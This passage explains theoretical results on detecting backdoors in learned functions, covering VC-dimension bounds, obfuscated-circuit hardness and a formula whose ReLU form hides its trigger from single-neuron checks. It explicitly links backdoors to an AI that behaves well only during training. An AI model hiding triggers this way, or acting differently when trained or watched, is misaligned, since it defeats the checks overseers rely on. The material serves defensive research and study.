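With unlimited computing time, the defender can test an input for the trigger by relearning the function she received. She draws a small sample of inputs, labels them with that function's outputs, and learns a new function from them. If the sample is small compared with 1/ε, it probably contains no input where the backdoor changes the output, so the new function predicts the clean output. She repeats this several times and flags the input she is testing if the majority prediction differs from the received function's output.

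A defender can reliably detect a backdoor exactly when ε, the fraction of inputs the backdoor affects, is small compared with 1 divided by the VC dimension of the class of functions. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the functions in the class can label in every possible way. If the VC dimension is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, the proof by Christiano and colleagues limits the defender's error to about 1.5%. With a VC dimension of a million, the same backdoor could leave the defender close to guessing. The VC dimension of ReLU networks grows with the number of weights, and theorists bound it by counting activation patterns in the worst case.

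A rarer trigger is harder to find with random queries but easier for the defender to notice when it arrives, because the attacker has to make the function stranger to fit it in.

When the defender's computing time is limited, the possibility of defense depends on the class of functions. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defense exists for every class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast defense exists for the class of all logic circuits of polynomial size. In their construction, the attacker obfuscates the function and changes its answer on a single input. Even a defender who has both the code and the trigger can then do only negligibly better than guessing whether the function was changed. ReLU networks can imitate logic circuits, so under the same assumptions no fast defense can protect all networks. Christiano and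 colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce this construction, but they find it plausible that training obfuscates a network in a looser sense.

The game also favors the defender because the trigger is chosen at random, whereas real attackers choose their own. Christiano and colleagues show that the defense can fail completely if the attacker knows the trigger before choosing f, because the attacker can then make the clean f a function that already has a special case at the trigger. They are interested in backdoors as a model of an AI system that learns by itself to behave well only during training, and in that case no one picks the trigger at random either.

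### When a rare path gives the trigger away

A rare path is enough to detect the trigger in a decision tree. A decision tree asks a series of yes/no questions about the input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. A leaf at depth k, meaning one reached after k questions, receives one in 2^k of all uniformly random inputs. Suppose the original tree has 1,000 leaves and the backdoored tree differs from it on at most one input in 2^60. All inputs that share the trigger's leaf in both trees get the wrong answer from the backdoored tree, so the depths of the two leaves must add up to at least 60. The chance that a randomly chosen trigger reaches a leaf at depth 30 or more in the original tree is at most 1,000 / 2^30, or about one in a million. Its depth in the backdoored tree is therefore almost certainly at least 30, and the defender can detect it by running the tree once and counting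 the questions.

This is the picture of the logic bomb, with a proof attached. It would be natural to try the same thing in a circuit or a neural network and flag any input that puts some part of it in a rare state. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample, found by Thomas Read. The clean formula is "x_n and x_(n−1)". The backdoored version with four inputs is

((x1 or (x4 and x2)) and x2 or (x4 and x3)) and x3,

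which gives a different answer only for the input (1, 1, 1, 0). Longer versions follow the same scheme, and with 30 inputs the trigger is one input in about a billion. Yet at every gate, each combination of incoming values occurs for at least one random input in eight.

We can translate the gates into ReLU neurons, with ReLU(a + b − 1) for "and" and 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) for "or". On inputs of 0 and 1, every neuron then outputs only 0 or 1 and is on for at least an eighth of random inputs. No neuron is dormant or has an output of unusual magnitude, so checks on single neurons would find nothing. The trigger produces a rare joint state across many neurons, but so do many other inputs. In the 30-input version, almost half of all inputs produce a joint state shared with at most one other input.

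Multiplying out the formula changes this. It becomes "(x1 and x2 and x3) or (x4 and x3)", whose first part is true for only one input in eight, or about one in 500 million in the 30-input version. So whether a backdoor lies on a rare path can depend on how the function is written. Christiano and colleagues suggest rewriting a formula before looking for rare patterns, but they have few examples of defenses that inspect a function's internals in this way.
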